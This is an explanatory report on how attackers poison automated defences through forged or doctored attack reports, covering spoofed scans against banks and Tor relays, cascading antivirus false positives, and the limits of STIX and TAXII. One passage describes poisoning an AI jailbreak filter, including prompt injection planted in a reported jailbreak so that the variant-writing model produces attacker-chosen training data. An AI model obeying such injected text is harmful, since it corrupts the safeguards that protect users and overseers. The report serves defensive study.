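# How attackers can poison automated defences through public attack reports

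## How automated defences learn from reported attacks

Automated defences are programs that block hostile activity on networks and online services without a person deciding each case. Many learn from attack reports, which are addresses, files, prompts or written accounts that somebody has submitted or collected as evidence of an attack. For example, a firewall loads a new list of hostile internet addresses, or an AI company retrains the program that screens requests to its chatbot. Anyone who can influence the reports can therefore influence what the defence blocks. Poisoning a defence means supplying data to corrupt what it learns.

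In April 2019 somebody began scanning the internet using forged return addresses that belonged to Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and SunTrust. Scanning means sending connection requests to many machines to see which ones answer. Attackers often do it before a break-in, so security products treat it as a warning sign. According to CyberScoop's *Someone is spoofing big bank IP addresses*, many people concluded that the banks' addresses were malicious, and some security vendors blocked them. The banks then had to contact each of those vendors to explain the mistake. Andrew Morris, founder of the traffic-mapping company GreyNoise, thought there was too little traffic for an attempt to knock anything offline. He suggested that the sender, whom nobody had identified, wanted firewalls to block the banks, which would embarrass the firms selling the firewalls.

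The trick works because the sender of a packet, the basic unit of internet traffic, writes the return address on it. Completing a connection under a false address is much harder, because the receiving machine sends its answer to that address and waits for a correct reply, and the forger never sees the answer. Unfinished connections are common. In one week covered by GreyNoise's *Threat Signals*, 242,666 new scanning addresses appeared to be in Hong Kong, and 99.7% of them never completed a connection, so GreyNoise could not verify that the traffic came from those addresses. Anyone who reported the banks in 2019 may have done so in good faith, because the forged evidence made the innocent banks look like attackers.

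### From report to rule

Few defenders gather all their reports themselves. Many load a threat feed, which is a regularly updated stream of indicators. Indicators are machine-readable signs of an attack, such as an address, a domain or a file fingerprint. Cloudflare's *What is a threat intelligence feed?* lists the usual sources, including analysis of traffic and malware, web crawling, openly shared data and measurements from a security company's own customers. Some feeds go straight into security tools without a person reading them first.

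Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, group the work of a threat intelligence team into six stages, from planning through collection, processing, analysis and dissemination to feedback. Poisoning concerns a narrower stretch of that cycle, the path from a report to a working rule. It has five steps:

1. Collect reports from users, sensors, customers or other feeds.
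2. Check them, to decide which ones count as evidence of a real attack.
3. Expand or generalise them, by producing variants of a reported item or by extracting what several items have in common.
4. Learn a rule, such as an address to block or a pattern to match.
5. Deploy the rule on live traffic.

AbuseIPDB, a public service for reporting hostile addresses, is a simple example. Anyone can file a report, and a program using a free account can submit 1,000 a day. The firewall described in Danami's *How can I enable AbuseIPDB support?* can both submit addresses automatically and load the resulting blocklist. AbuseIPDB's *Reporting Policy* requires each report to describe in detail an attack no more than 60 days old. It bars reports of traffic whose source address was probably forged, and accepts reports of ordinary connections only if the connection was completed. It also bars reports based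 on AbuseIPDB's own score, because they would be circular.

AbuseIPDB does little more than pool the reports on each address into a score from 0 to 100, which users may treat as grounds for blocking. AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the score's base value as the natural logarithm of the number of distinct reporters, with each report losing weight as it ages. Ten reporters give a base of 2.3, and a hundred give only twice that, 4.6. AbuseIPDB designed the formula so that no single reporter can dominate. But a hundred honest people who all received the same forged scan would still count as a hundred reporters, which is why the rule about completed connections matters so much.

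A signature generator uses the contents of traffic to produce signatures, which are patterns that a filter matches against traffic or files to recognise an attack. Kim and Karp (2004) built Autograph, a system that generates signatures for worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Autograph collects incoming traffic and flags any outside address that has tried and failed to reach more than a set number of internal machines. Kim and Karp deliberately kept this check crude. Successful connections from a flagged address go into a pool of suspicious traffic. Autograph cuts the pool's contents into blocks, counts how many connections contain each block, and proposes the most frequent blocks as signatures.

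The newest of the three examples protects AI models from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The method in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) starts with a jailbreak that worked but was caught in a later review of the model's output. A second AI model writes many variants of it, and the defender retrains a filter on the variants together with harmless queries. With a single example of each jailbreak strategy, the best version of the method cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

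### Why defenders automate

Attacks spread faster than people can review them. When Kim and Karp wrote, network operators made worm signatures by hand. They noticed odd traffic, compared notes, studied recordings and published a pattern. This took hours or longer, enough time for a worm to infect a large share of vulnerable machines. In a simulated outbreak with 63 monitors, the quickest monitor took nearly 4,000 seconds to collect five copies of the worm. Sharing the addresses of scanning machines among the monitors cut this to about 1,500 seconds.

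A worm stands out less from ordinary traffic early in an outbreak, so a system that generates signatures quickly, from little evidence, is more likely to turn harmless content into a signature. Kim and Karp did find a setting at which Autograph produced the right signature before the worm had reached 2% of vulnerable machines, with no signature that blocked harmless traffic, but their test did not include an attacker feeding the system false evidence. They also considered having people vet each signature, but judged that this would conflict with catching a new worm in time.

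The pressure has grown since. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from the security firm Mandiant for the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop is partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. The mean time from a software flaw's patch to its exploitation was an estimated minus seven days, so attackers were routinely using flaws before a fix existed. No defence could collect reports and learn a rule in 22 seconds, so the hand-off figure is better evidence for responding automatically to an alert than for learning automatically from strangers' reports, though products tend to combine the two.

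### Counting errors and poison

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into attack and harmless. It usually learns to do this from labelled examples, called its training set. Huang and colleagues used a training set of 3,000 jailbreak variants labelled "attack" and 3,000 ordinary user queries labelled "harmless".

Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks in a day. It blocks 50 harmless requests (false positives) and lets 10 attacks through (false negatives). Its false positive rate is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%, and its false negative rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. In all, it blocks 90 attacks and 50 harmless requests, so more than a third of the requests it blocks are harmless. When attacks are rare, a classifier with a low false positive rate can still annoy many legitimate users.

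The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker supplied or caused to be included. Huang and colleagues' set-up expands 900 reported jailbreaks into the 3,000 variants, a little over three each. Eighteen planted reports therefore become about 60 training examples, which is 1% of the 6,000 in the training set. Those 18 are 2% of the reports, so a poisoning rate is hard to interpret without knowing which total it refers to.

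The share of training data an attacker controls also depends on whether it is measured in messages or words. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that 101 planted emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the SpamBayes filter so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. But these emails were huge and stuffed with vocabulary. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

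Prompt injection is text placed in data that an AI model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. When a model is used to expand each reported attack into about three training examples, one planted report can carry such text. If the model follows it, the resulting examples can contain whatever the attacker chose, all labelled "attack".

### Poisoning, evasion, flooding and compromise

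*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, separates poisoning from evasion by when each happens. Poisoning happens while the defence is learning, and evasion happens afterwards. Evasion disguises a particular attack so that the existing rule misses it, as when a spammer swaps a giveaway word for a rarer synonym, but it leaves the filter unchanged. The paper traces the first poisoning attacks to those on worm signature generators in 2006 and spam filters in 2008.

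Flooding overwhelms the people or machines that process the input. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an attacker who sends spam with the victim's address as the sender. Bounced messages, holiday replies and angry answers then bury the victim's real mail without affecting the spam filter's training. Attackers can flood the reviewers of attack reports in the same way. If a team can read 100 reports a day and receives 5,000 worthless ones, genuine reports are delayed even if the flood creates no false rules. A flood can also include poisoned reports, which tired reviewers are more likely to let through.

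An attacker who compromises the defender's own systems doesn't need reports. For example, an intruder who breaks into a feed's server can edit the list directly. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security, whose remedies include access controls and patching.

The distinction between poisoning and evasion is unclear for blocklists. Barreno and colleagues describe an attacker who sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine, so that a defence blocks that machine. This is nearly the bank case, and they class it with attacks that leave training alone, because it changes the list of blocked machines but not the classifier. The distinction hardly matters for a defence that turns reports into rules. The attacker has caused a new rule to exist and chosen whom it affects, and the rule stays in force after the forged traffic stops, so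 this report treats the attack as poisoning.

### Two aims, and how one leads to the other

An attacker may want the defence to block harmless use, which security researchers call an attack on availability. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who gets a competitor's sales traffic blocked as an intrusion. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends the victim spam full of rival firms' names, so that the filter later hides the rivals' bids. An attacker may instead want the defence to miss a certain kind of attack, which researchers call an attack on integrity.

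An attacker can also get attacks past a filter without teaching it that any attack is harmless. If planted reports make the filter block too many harmless requests, people may loosen it. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks everything from 50 up. Planted reports raise the scores of ordinary requests, and false positives climb from 50 a day to 500. The operator then raises the threshold to 80. False positives fall back to 50 a day, but attacks that score between 50 and 80 now get through, and the filter misses perhaps 30 attacks in 100 where it used to miss 10.

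Huang and colleagues name this trade as one reason to cause false positives, and Nelson and colleagues expect some victims to switch the spam filter off altogether. A filter can also be loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after retraining so that the filter refuses as many requests as it did before. If poison had raised the scores of ordinary queries in general, that step could turn false positives into missed attacks. Resetting the threshold would also give little protection against a narrow attack, because if the only new refusals were of questions about molecular biology, the overall refusal rate would barely change.

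Recipients can gradually lose trust in reports in the same way. On the NANOG mailing list for network operators, one operator asked others to send a security firm's automated abuse reports to their spam folders. Forged packets, like those that led to complaints against the Tor anonymity network, had caused too many false accusations. Anyone who followed the advice would also miss any accurate reports the firm sent.

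### Four conditions

Poisoning through attack reports needs four things to hold at once, and each invites an obvious objection.

1. Outsiders can get reports in. A defender could accept reports only from its own sensors or from members it has vetted. That keeps out false reporters, but a sensor still records whatever strangers send it, as the bank case showed.

2. The defence accepts reports without independent proof. Many services do check, and AbuseIPDB's demand for a completed connection would exclude the forged scans of 2019 if every reporter obeyed it. A check may also prove too little: a jailbreak can be perfectly genuine and still carry text that the attacker added to mislead the learner.

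3. The learned rule reaches beyond the reported item. An exact match on one malicious file should harm nobody else. An address is different, since a block on it stops everything the address sends, including traffic that has nothing to do with the report, and a retrained classifier judges inputs that no one has ever reported.

4. The rule takes effect before anyone notices the error. Victims complain and operators do correct mistakes; abuse.ch's *False Positives* publishes recent removals from its community-run threat lists, with a way for machines to fetch them. A correction helps only where it arrives, however. The banks had to approach vendors one at a time, and somebody whose question a chatbot wrongly refuses may never learn that a filter was the cause.

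## False accusations that reached real blocklists and antivirus products

A false report can come from a reporter who lies, or from an honest reporter whom somebody else has fooled. The remedies differ, so it helps to ask both whether the reporter is honest and whether the evidence is real. A reporter is honest if they believe what they report. Evidence is real if nobody has doctored it, so a packet must have come from its stated source address, and a file must be as its maker left it. The answers combine in four ways.

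| | Real evidence | Forged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest reporter** | Usually an accurate report, though products can still misjudge a harmless file (Dr.Web's tests) | Monitors record forged traffic and accuse an innocent party in good faith (the banks in 2019, Tor in 2024) |
| **Dishonest reporter** | Somebody knowingly calls a genuine, harmless file malicious (the antivirus test of 2010) | Somebody doctors a file and submits it as suspicious (the uploads of 2012 and 2013) |

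Vetting the people who send reports helps only against dishonest reporters. A trusted member of a sharing group can pass on forged evidence as easily as a stranger can. Checking for forgery would not have helped in the 2010 test, because the files were genuine and only the verdict on them was false. One incident can also involve both dishonest and honest reporters, as when someone uploads a doctored file and an antivirus company, usually acting in good faith, passes it on to its partners.

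### Forged scans against the Tor network

Tor is an anonymity network that passes encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteer-run servers called relays. Only the last relay, the exit relay, connects to ordinary websites, so it attracts complaints when a Tor user misbehaves. The other relays connect only to Tor's own servers and users. In the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024), one operator of non-exit relays wrote that the complaints that autumn were the first in ten years.

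They began on 20 October 2024 with Tor's directory authorities, the servers that keep the list of available relays, as gus (2024), in *Defending the Tor network*, recounts for the Tor Project. Complaints about ordinary relays followed. The attack probably worked like this:

1. The attacker found a network that let its customers send packets under any return address.
2. From there the attacker sent connection requests to machines all over the internet, with the addresses of Tor servers as the senders. The requests went to port 22, where the remote-login service SSH normally listens.
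3. Monitoring systems on the receiving networks recorded what looked like a scan by Tor servers, and some of them automatically emailed a complaint to the company hosting each address.
4. Hosting companies, among them Hetzner and OVH, received the complaints. Many forwarded them to the relay operators, and some blocked or suspended the servers.

Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who blogs as delroth (2024), worked out most of this after Hetzner forwarded him a complaint in the early hours of 29 October. It listed 25 attempts to reach port 22 on one network in a little over an hour. Bourdon, who had done computer forensics, suspected malware but found none after searching for an hour or two. Then he noticed that strangers' machines were sending his server refusals of connections it had never requested. He checked two more of his relays, with different internet providers in different countries,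 and both were receiving the same refusals, which malware on one server could not explain.

The refusals were answers to the forged requests. A caller opens a connection by sending a short packet called a SYN. A receiver that accepts sends back a number it has picked, and the caller must acknowledge that number in a third packet. A forger never sees the number, and because it has 32 bits, a blind guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. A lone SYN therefore shows only that somebody put that address on a packet. A completed connection is good evidence that the caller could receive traffic sent to the address or watch it in transit. It doesn't establish who is to blame, since an intruder may control the machine or many people may share its address.

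The complaints seldom reflected this distinction. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) describes notices about many failed SSH logins, but a login can fail only after a connection is completed, so forged SYNs could not have produced those failures. The log in Bourdon's complaint contained only denied connection attempts. On the Tor mailing list, gus (2024) announced the end of the attack in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, and another operator described a complaint based on nine attempts over two days.

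Many of the complaints came from one company, WatchDogCyberDefense. Bourdon wrote to the NANOG list that the company told him it had confirmed its suspicions by looking up the source address on VirusTotal, a service that pools security companies' verdicts, and finding it listed as infected. *Re: A plea to ignore abuse reports* (Corallo, 2024) quotes his message and adds that large hosting companies receive too many worthless complaints to investigate them. Checking a second database adds little if its entries may rest on the same forged packets. AbuseIPDB guards against similar circular reporting by banning reports based on its own score. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that WatchDogCyberDefense later said it had begun working on a way to recognise forged addresses.

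The network where forged packets start has to stop them. Relay operators could do little, because the packets never passed through their servers. Since 1998, the standard advice has been for internet providers to accept from each customer only packets with that customer's own addresses, but some still don't. Filtering is much harder once a packet has reached a large carrier, which legitimately handles traffic from everywhere. In a statement that a forum user reposted in *Someone is attacking Tor right now*, Andrew Morris of GreyNoise advised hosting companies to ignore complaints about port 22 scans from a published list of Tor addresses. Meanwhile, Morris and others traced the traffic and got its source shut down on 7 November.

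### What the attack on Tor achieved

The Tor Project says the attack had no effect on people using Tor and took only a few relays offline temporarily. But it caused the volunteers a lot of work and worry. The day after the shutdown, some operators still needed their accounts restored, and some hosting companies were still blocking the directory authorities.

Some operators suspected that the damage was greater. One pointed out on the mailing list that most relay operators don't read it, so nobody there knew how many relays had gone down. The largest loss this operator knew of was ten servers, which one customer of the hosting company IONOS lost all at once. The customer wasn't sure that the complaints were the cause, and thought IONOS might have considered renting 13 servers at one euro a month to be abuse in itself. Another operator lost a relay when its host shut it down without saying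 anything. Vultr, another host, closed the four complaints against one operator who had explained what was happening.

Complaints kept arriving after 7 November, partly because hosting companies were still working through old ones. In the forum discussion of *Defending the Tor network*, an operator reported new stray replies on machines running relays but none on machines that had never run one. The operator first thought this meant the forging had continued, but later revised part of that explanation.

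Nobody has publicly established who did it. The Tor Project infers that the attacker wanted to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists. There is good reason to think so, because someone who scans from a forged address never sees the replies, which go to the address's real owner. Bourdon also considered whether someone had mistyped an address in a scanner's settings, but the traffic was too light and lasted too long, and a typo would be unlikely to hit one Tor server after another. SecurityWeek thought that attackers working for a government were likely culprits, but its only evidence was that some governments dislike Tor.

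In Dark Reading, Wendy Nather, an analyst at 451 Research, called this kind of attack a "reflective reputation attack, or blacklisting by proxy". She anticipated defences that would act on threat feeds without human review. Anyone who could forge a victim's address could then get the victim blocked through many feeds, and the victim would have to clear its name with each feed in turn, as the banks later had to. She concluded that a defence that reacts faster to a bad score must also be able to reverse its decision faster.

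Forged SYNs can also appear without any obvious victim. The security company Rapid7 (2020) examined large amounts of scanning traffic that never led to a completed connection. It could not tell which addresses were really involved, and suggested that the traffic might be intended to cause this confusion.

In October 2025, Tor relay operators again received notices from Hetzner about scanning, according to the thread *abuse report from relays in family 7EAAC49A7840D33B62FA276429F3B03C92AA9327* (2025). The notices came from Hetzner's own scan detector rather than an outside complainant. One participant asked whether the connections had been completed. Without an answer, the notices are weak evidence of either a real scan or another forgery.

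### Harmless files that other vendors condemned

An antivirus company can make the same mistake by accepting another company's verdict on a file without examining the file itself. VirusTotal checks each uploaded file with scanners from many companies. When some scanners flag a file, VirusTotal also sends it to the companies whose scanners did not, so that they can investigate. Those companies can flag the file too without investigating it first.

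In 2009, a German computer magazine tested whether one antivirus company's false detection would spread to others. It created a clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were flagging it. Kaspersky repeated the test with more files and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010.

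Later accounts disagree about how many files there were and who created them. Reuters wrote that Kaspersky created ten, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said 20, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) credited ten to the German magazine. Securelist's first-hand account, *On the way to better testing*, resolves the disagreement. Kaspersky made 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten, and uploaded all 20 several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten marked files.

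The other ten files could have served as a control. If other products had flagged them too, the cause would have been something suspicious in the files, not Kaspersky's verdict, but Securelist gives no result for them. It acknowledges that aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting unfamiliar malware) probably caused some of the detections. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the research team at rival company ESET, adds that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files, and that one flagged them just as "suspicious". So "up to 14" is a maximum, and some of the 14 may have reached their verdicts independently.

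Kaspersky Lab later said that its test could not have caused false positives, because the files were useless as well as harmless. But ESET's researchers had already reported that at least two products also flagged a trivial program made with the same compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program. They wondered whether some vendor had learned from Kaspersky's files to distrust anything that looked similar. If so, the false verdict had spread beyond the useless test files to programs that people might use.

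Both companies blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers typically ran hundreds of thousands of files through each product, far too many to examine. Some treated a file as malicious if enough scanners flagged it, and ESET's researchers mention one test that set the threshold at four. A product that correctly left a harmless file alone could then lose points for missing malware. Kaspersky's Magnus Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley soon published a joint statement on Securelist, *Cascading false positives*, which called this a serious problem and recommended smaller tests on properly checked files.

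Better evidence of copying came by accident two months later. In March 2010 the Spanish company Panda Security released a harmless file that let customers check their connection to its servers. Panda's own product flagged the file on purpose. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* lists the detections that followed. On 20 March Kaspersky flagged the file as Bredolab, a real but unrelated malware family. By mid-May more than 20 scanners were flagging it, and 15 of them, including Kaspersky's, used the name Bredolab. Two also repeated "djl", Kaspersky's suffix for the particular variant. Scanners that had each found the file suspicious independently would be unlikely to choose the same wrong name. Kaspersky, which had complained of copying in January, was the source of the error, and it withdrew the detection by early June.

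Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity that Dr.Web had slightly modified two clean files and sent them to a testing laboratory, saying that they were clean. The laboratory reported that seven products flagged them. A week later half of the products did, though Dr.Web itself never had. Sharov is the only source for this, and he was speaking about competitors more than three years afterwards. If his account is right, the later products apparently copied the verdict of the earlier ones, even though the files were harmless and Dr.Web had said so.

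### What a copied verdict is worth

Agreement among scanners is strong evidence only if each has examined the file. Suppose five scanners each wrongly flag 2% of harmless files, and a company blocks any file that at least three of them flag. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly three flag a given harmless file is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², where 10 is the number of ways to choose three scanners out of five. Adding the much smaller chances that four or all five flag it gives 0.0000776, so the company would wrongly block about 1 harmless file in 13,000.

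Now suppose four of the scanners copy the fifth. All five are wrong whenever the fifth is, which happens with 1 harmless file in 50. The company wrongly blocks about 260 times as many files as before, and each block appears to have unanimous support.

Two copiers have the same effect as four. If only one scanner copies another and the remaining three work independently, at least three are wrong about 1 file in 850. With two copiers, the original and its copies supply all three votes, so the rate returns to 1 in 50 however accurate the other two scanners are.

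The calculation applies to accidental errors. An attacker can deliberately choose a file that a particular scanner will misjudge. The attacker has to fool three of five scanners if all five are independent, but if two of them copy a third, fooling that third one is enough.

Real products fall somewhere between independence and copying. Some license the same scanning engine or use similar heuristics, and three of the entries in Panda's list are McAfee products. Copying is also useful. Panda reported tens of thousands of new malware variants a day, and a company that ignored its rivals' findings would miss attacks they had already identified. The danger is counting a copied verdict as a second opinion. A confidence score attached to shared data does not prevent this unless it is clear who examined the item.

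### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

By 2012, somebody was exploiting this trust with altered files. *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015) describes what happened to the company its author runs as chief executive. For several months, the company's laboratory received copies of three legitimate programs to which somebody had added pieces of malicious code: the client for the Steam games platform, a games program from Mail.ru and the QQ messaging program. The company's systems correctly classed the slightly modified copies as malicious and stored them for comparison. When the real makers released updates in November 2012, the systems found that the new versions closely resembled the stored copies and flagged them too.

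A few months later, on 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began to flag an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small utility. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that hundreds of thousands of customers were affected. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, then traced them to hundreds of clean files that somebody had fed its automated systems the day before. The files contained fragments of Microsoft's and other vendors' signatures, so the systems misclassified them as disguised malware and generated signatures that also matched the harmless code in them.

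*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports about 300 doctored clean files between 6 March and 12 April, and from the end of April about 2,000 junk files that apparently tested for weaknesses in signatures. None had turned up on a customer's computer, but many vendors wrote signatures for them and passed them on. One of Microsoft's partners had its own false positive because it had copied a signature. Two of the files reached the August test collection of AV-Test, an independent laboratory. Vendors had given the files to services that pool samples, and the testers, who relied on the vendors, got them from those services. Products that failed to flag the two files risked a lower score, which gave their makers a reason to flag them.

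Batchelder and Jia thought somebody was doing all this to learn how the industry's automation worked, and might later use it to make a chosen company's product block a chosen victim's software. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened to Microsoft and found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive.

Other companies received doctored files too. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, formerly AVG's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the files arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years until early 2013. Avast found altered copies of many network drivers, the software that lets a computer use its network hardware. The damage is hard to estimate because antivirus products flag harmless files for many other reasons, and companies often catch these errors after a few customers complain.

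### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees accused the company of tricking competitors into false positives, on and off for more than ten years and most heavily between 2009 and 2013. By their account, Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying rival products for this purpose, then altered common programs to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. They said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals he thought were copying his software.

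Kaspersky Lab denied running any such campaign and pointed out that it had been among the victims in 2012. Later that month, Reuters published extracts from 2009 emails in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to tell his staff to consider "rubbing out" AVG. Kaspersky Lab (2015) repeated its denial and said that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

It is well established that somebody planted doctored files. Microsoft described them publicly almost two years before the accusation, and AVG, Avast and Kaspersky all reported receiving them. The case against Kaspersky rests on the disputed emails and on two people whom Reuters did not name and who declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence connecting the company with the printer incident. The passage from a 2017 US intelligence memo in Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on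 Kaspersky Labs* attributes the accusations to international media, so it does not add independent support.

The 2010 test shows that Kaspersky understood the weakness and resented being copied. But the company also demonstrated the weakness to a roomful of journalists, so many other people understood it too. Kaspersky was itself a victim in 2012, which counts in its favour, though the details of that attack come from its own account. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity that he wasn't convinced Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

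Neither the culprit nor the motive is clear. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013. According to Eugene Kaspersky, some attendees suspected another antivirus vendor, while others thought that a capable attacker was adjusting malware to escape detection. Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, suspected malware writers of tricking the industry for fun. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit, because he thought it more important to fix the systems that had trusted the files.

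### Later changes and a later case

By 2015 security executives were telling Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies accepted a competitor's verdict less readily. AVG said the bad samples stopped after it set up filters for them. The industry also began to share information about files known to be clean. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) describes one such exchange and a VirusTotal project to deal with false detections of large software makers' files.

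False evidence can also make something malicious look trustworthy. In *Protecting the Protector*, a presentation on Microsoft's defences, Parikh (2018) mentions artificial traffic designed to quickly win a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher.

Researchers at McAfee found a less clear-cut case on VirusTotal involving ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used a program to generate many altered copies of a sample from a common ransomware family, then uploaded them. Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study* records that several vendors classed the copies as members of the family even though most of them would not run. The 2023 entry in AVID, a database of weaknesses in AI systems, adds that all the samples had the same compile time, which suggests a common origin.

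Blocking a broken copy of ransomware harms nobody directly, but a classifier trained on thousands of such copies could learn to recognise traces of the program that altered them. It could then miss working ransomware or flag harmless files with the same traces. According to the case study, the copies poisoned the data from which classifiers learn to identify the ransomware family. The vendors' labels are good evidence that the copies got into that data, but not that any product misjudged another file as a result.

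## What STIX and TAXII do and do not vouch for

An antivirus company that copies a rival's verdict often can't tell whether anyone examined the file. Users of threat feeds have the same difficulty, and how much they can learn about an indicator's origin depends largely on two standards, STIX and TAXII. STIX is a machine-readable format for describing threats and indicators. TAXII is a protocol for sending and fetching threat data, usually in STIX format. Both build on earlier specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and the standards body OASIS (2021) approved version 2.1 of each in June 2021. A draft revision, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), mostly corrects mistakes and adds vocabulary.

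### How a shared indicator is built

A STIX indicator is a short structured record built around a pattern that a security product can search for, such as an address or a file fingerprint. It must also have an identifier, the times it was created and last changed, and a date from which it is valid. Most other fields that would help a recipient decide whether to trust it are optional.

The creator field in a STIX record points to another record that describes a person or organisation. Creators who want to stay anonymous can leave it out. The field doesn't prove who created the record, because anyone who can write a STIX record can name a well-known bank as its creator.

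The confidence field records how sure the creator is that the data are correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. If the field is missing, the confidence is unspecified, and each product needs its own rule for handling that. The number is often less precise than it looks. OASIS provides tables for converting other scales, and on the simplest scale "high" becomes 85. An indicator marked 85 may therefore reflect an analyst's choice of "high" from a short list rather than a measurement of how often such indicators are right.

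An indicator must have a start date, but an end date is optional. Without an end date, the indicator stays valid indefinitely. This works well for a file fingerprint, because a malicious file stays malicious, but poorly for an internet address, which a criminal may rent in March and a shop may have by June.

A creator who finds a mistake can revoke the indicator. Revocation is permanent and covers every earlier version. But OASIS lets developers decide how their products handle a revoked indicator, so a firewall could keep blocking the address without breaking the standard.

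Only the creator is allowed to revoke an indicator or issue a new version, but the record contains nothing that lets a recipient check who did so. An attacker who can publish to a feed that carries a genuine indicator could send a record with the same identifier and a later modification time, marked as revoked. A recipient that simply accepted the latest version would stop blocking a real threat. The feed's operator could prevent this by checking which account first supplied each identifier.

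Handling markings specify how recipients may share and use the data. Many groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colours range from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. Markings don't show whether an indicator is accurate, and they can make errors harder to correct. If a group's rules forbid members to pass on an indicator that contains an innocent company's address, the company may never find out why its customers can't reach it.

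### How others can support or dispute it

STIX lets other organisations comment on an indicator by publishing records that refer to its identifier. One such record is a sighting, which expresses the belief that someone has seen the indicator. It can include a count, a location, and a link to the raw observations, but only the reference to the indicator is compulsory. A count of zero means somebody looked for the indicator and didn't find it.

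Sightings are weaker evidence of malicious activity than they may appear. If an indicator lists the address of a popular cloud service, every organisation whose staff use the service will see that address in its traffic. Fifty organisations could truthfully report sightings after seeing only ordinary web browsing. Their reports would confirm that the address is in use, but they would support the accusation only if they included evidence of what the address was being used for.

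Sightings can also be counted twice, because a feed may add up earlier sightings and publish the total as a new one. OASIS provides an optional field for marking such summaries, so that recipients don't take them for primary evidence. If the field is left out, the default is "not a summary".

An opinion rates someone else's record on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with an optional explanation. OASIS gives the example of a security operator who gives an indicator one star because it is a false positive on the operator's own network. This is the most direct way to dispute an indicator within STIX. But OASIS does not specify how to interpret opinions and encourages each sharing community to write its own guidelines. Without such guidelines, a firewall could ignore ten strong disagreements, or an attacker could use ten accounts to discredit a genuine indicator.

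### How TAXII controls reading and writing

A TAXII server holds indicators in collections, and programs called clients connect to it to fetch or add them. An exchange normally works like this:

1. The client opens an encrypted web connection, and the server presents a certificate that shows which site it is.
2. The client identifies itself, commonly with a user name and password, though a server can also accept client certificates or other methods.
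3. The server tells the client which collections are available and, for each, whether that client may read and whether it may write.
4. A client with permission to write uploads its records. The server reports how many it has added, how many failed and how many are still waiting.

OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) leaves the choice of who gets these permissions to each sharing community, vendor or product. One community might let every member write to a collection, while another lets members read it but only its own analysts write to it. A server product may let its operator switch off authentication. OASIS recommends checking every client individually and warns that simple passwords are rarely adequate for sensitive information.

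A successful upload means that the server has stored the record. A community can review records before or after they are stored, but TAXII does not require it. OASIS does call for both servers and clients to validate the format and contents of what they receive, even over a secure connection. The checks it mentions, such as limits on document size, protect the receiving program but don't establish whether an accused address did anything wrong.

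The server can identify the account that uploaded a record, but TAXII has no standard field for passing this on to readers. The catalogue that a client can request lists each record's identifier, version, format and the time the server added it. The creator named inside the record may not be the uploader, and often shouldn't be, because republishers are supposed to keep the original creator's name on records they haven't changed. A server therefore can't simply reject every upload whose named creator differs from the account that sent it.

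### Four properties that people confuse

The phrase "trusted source" can refer to any of four properties, and an indicator can have some of them without the others. A recipient may still feel that an indicator described this way is safe to act on.

| Property | Secured by the standards | Only asserted by the sender | Left to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
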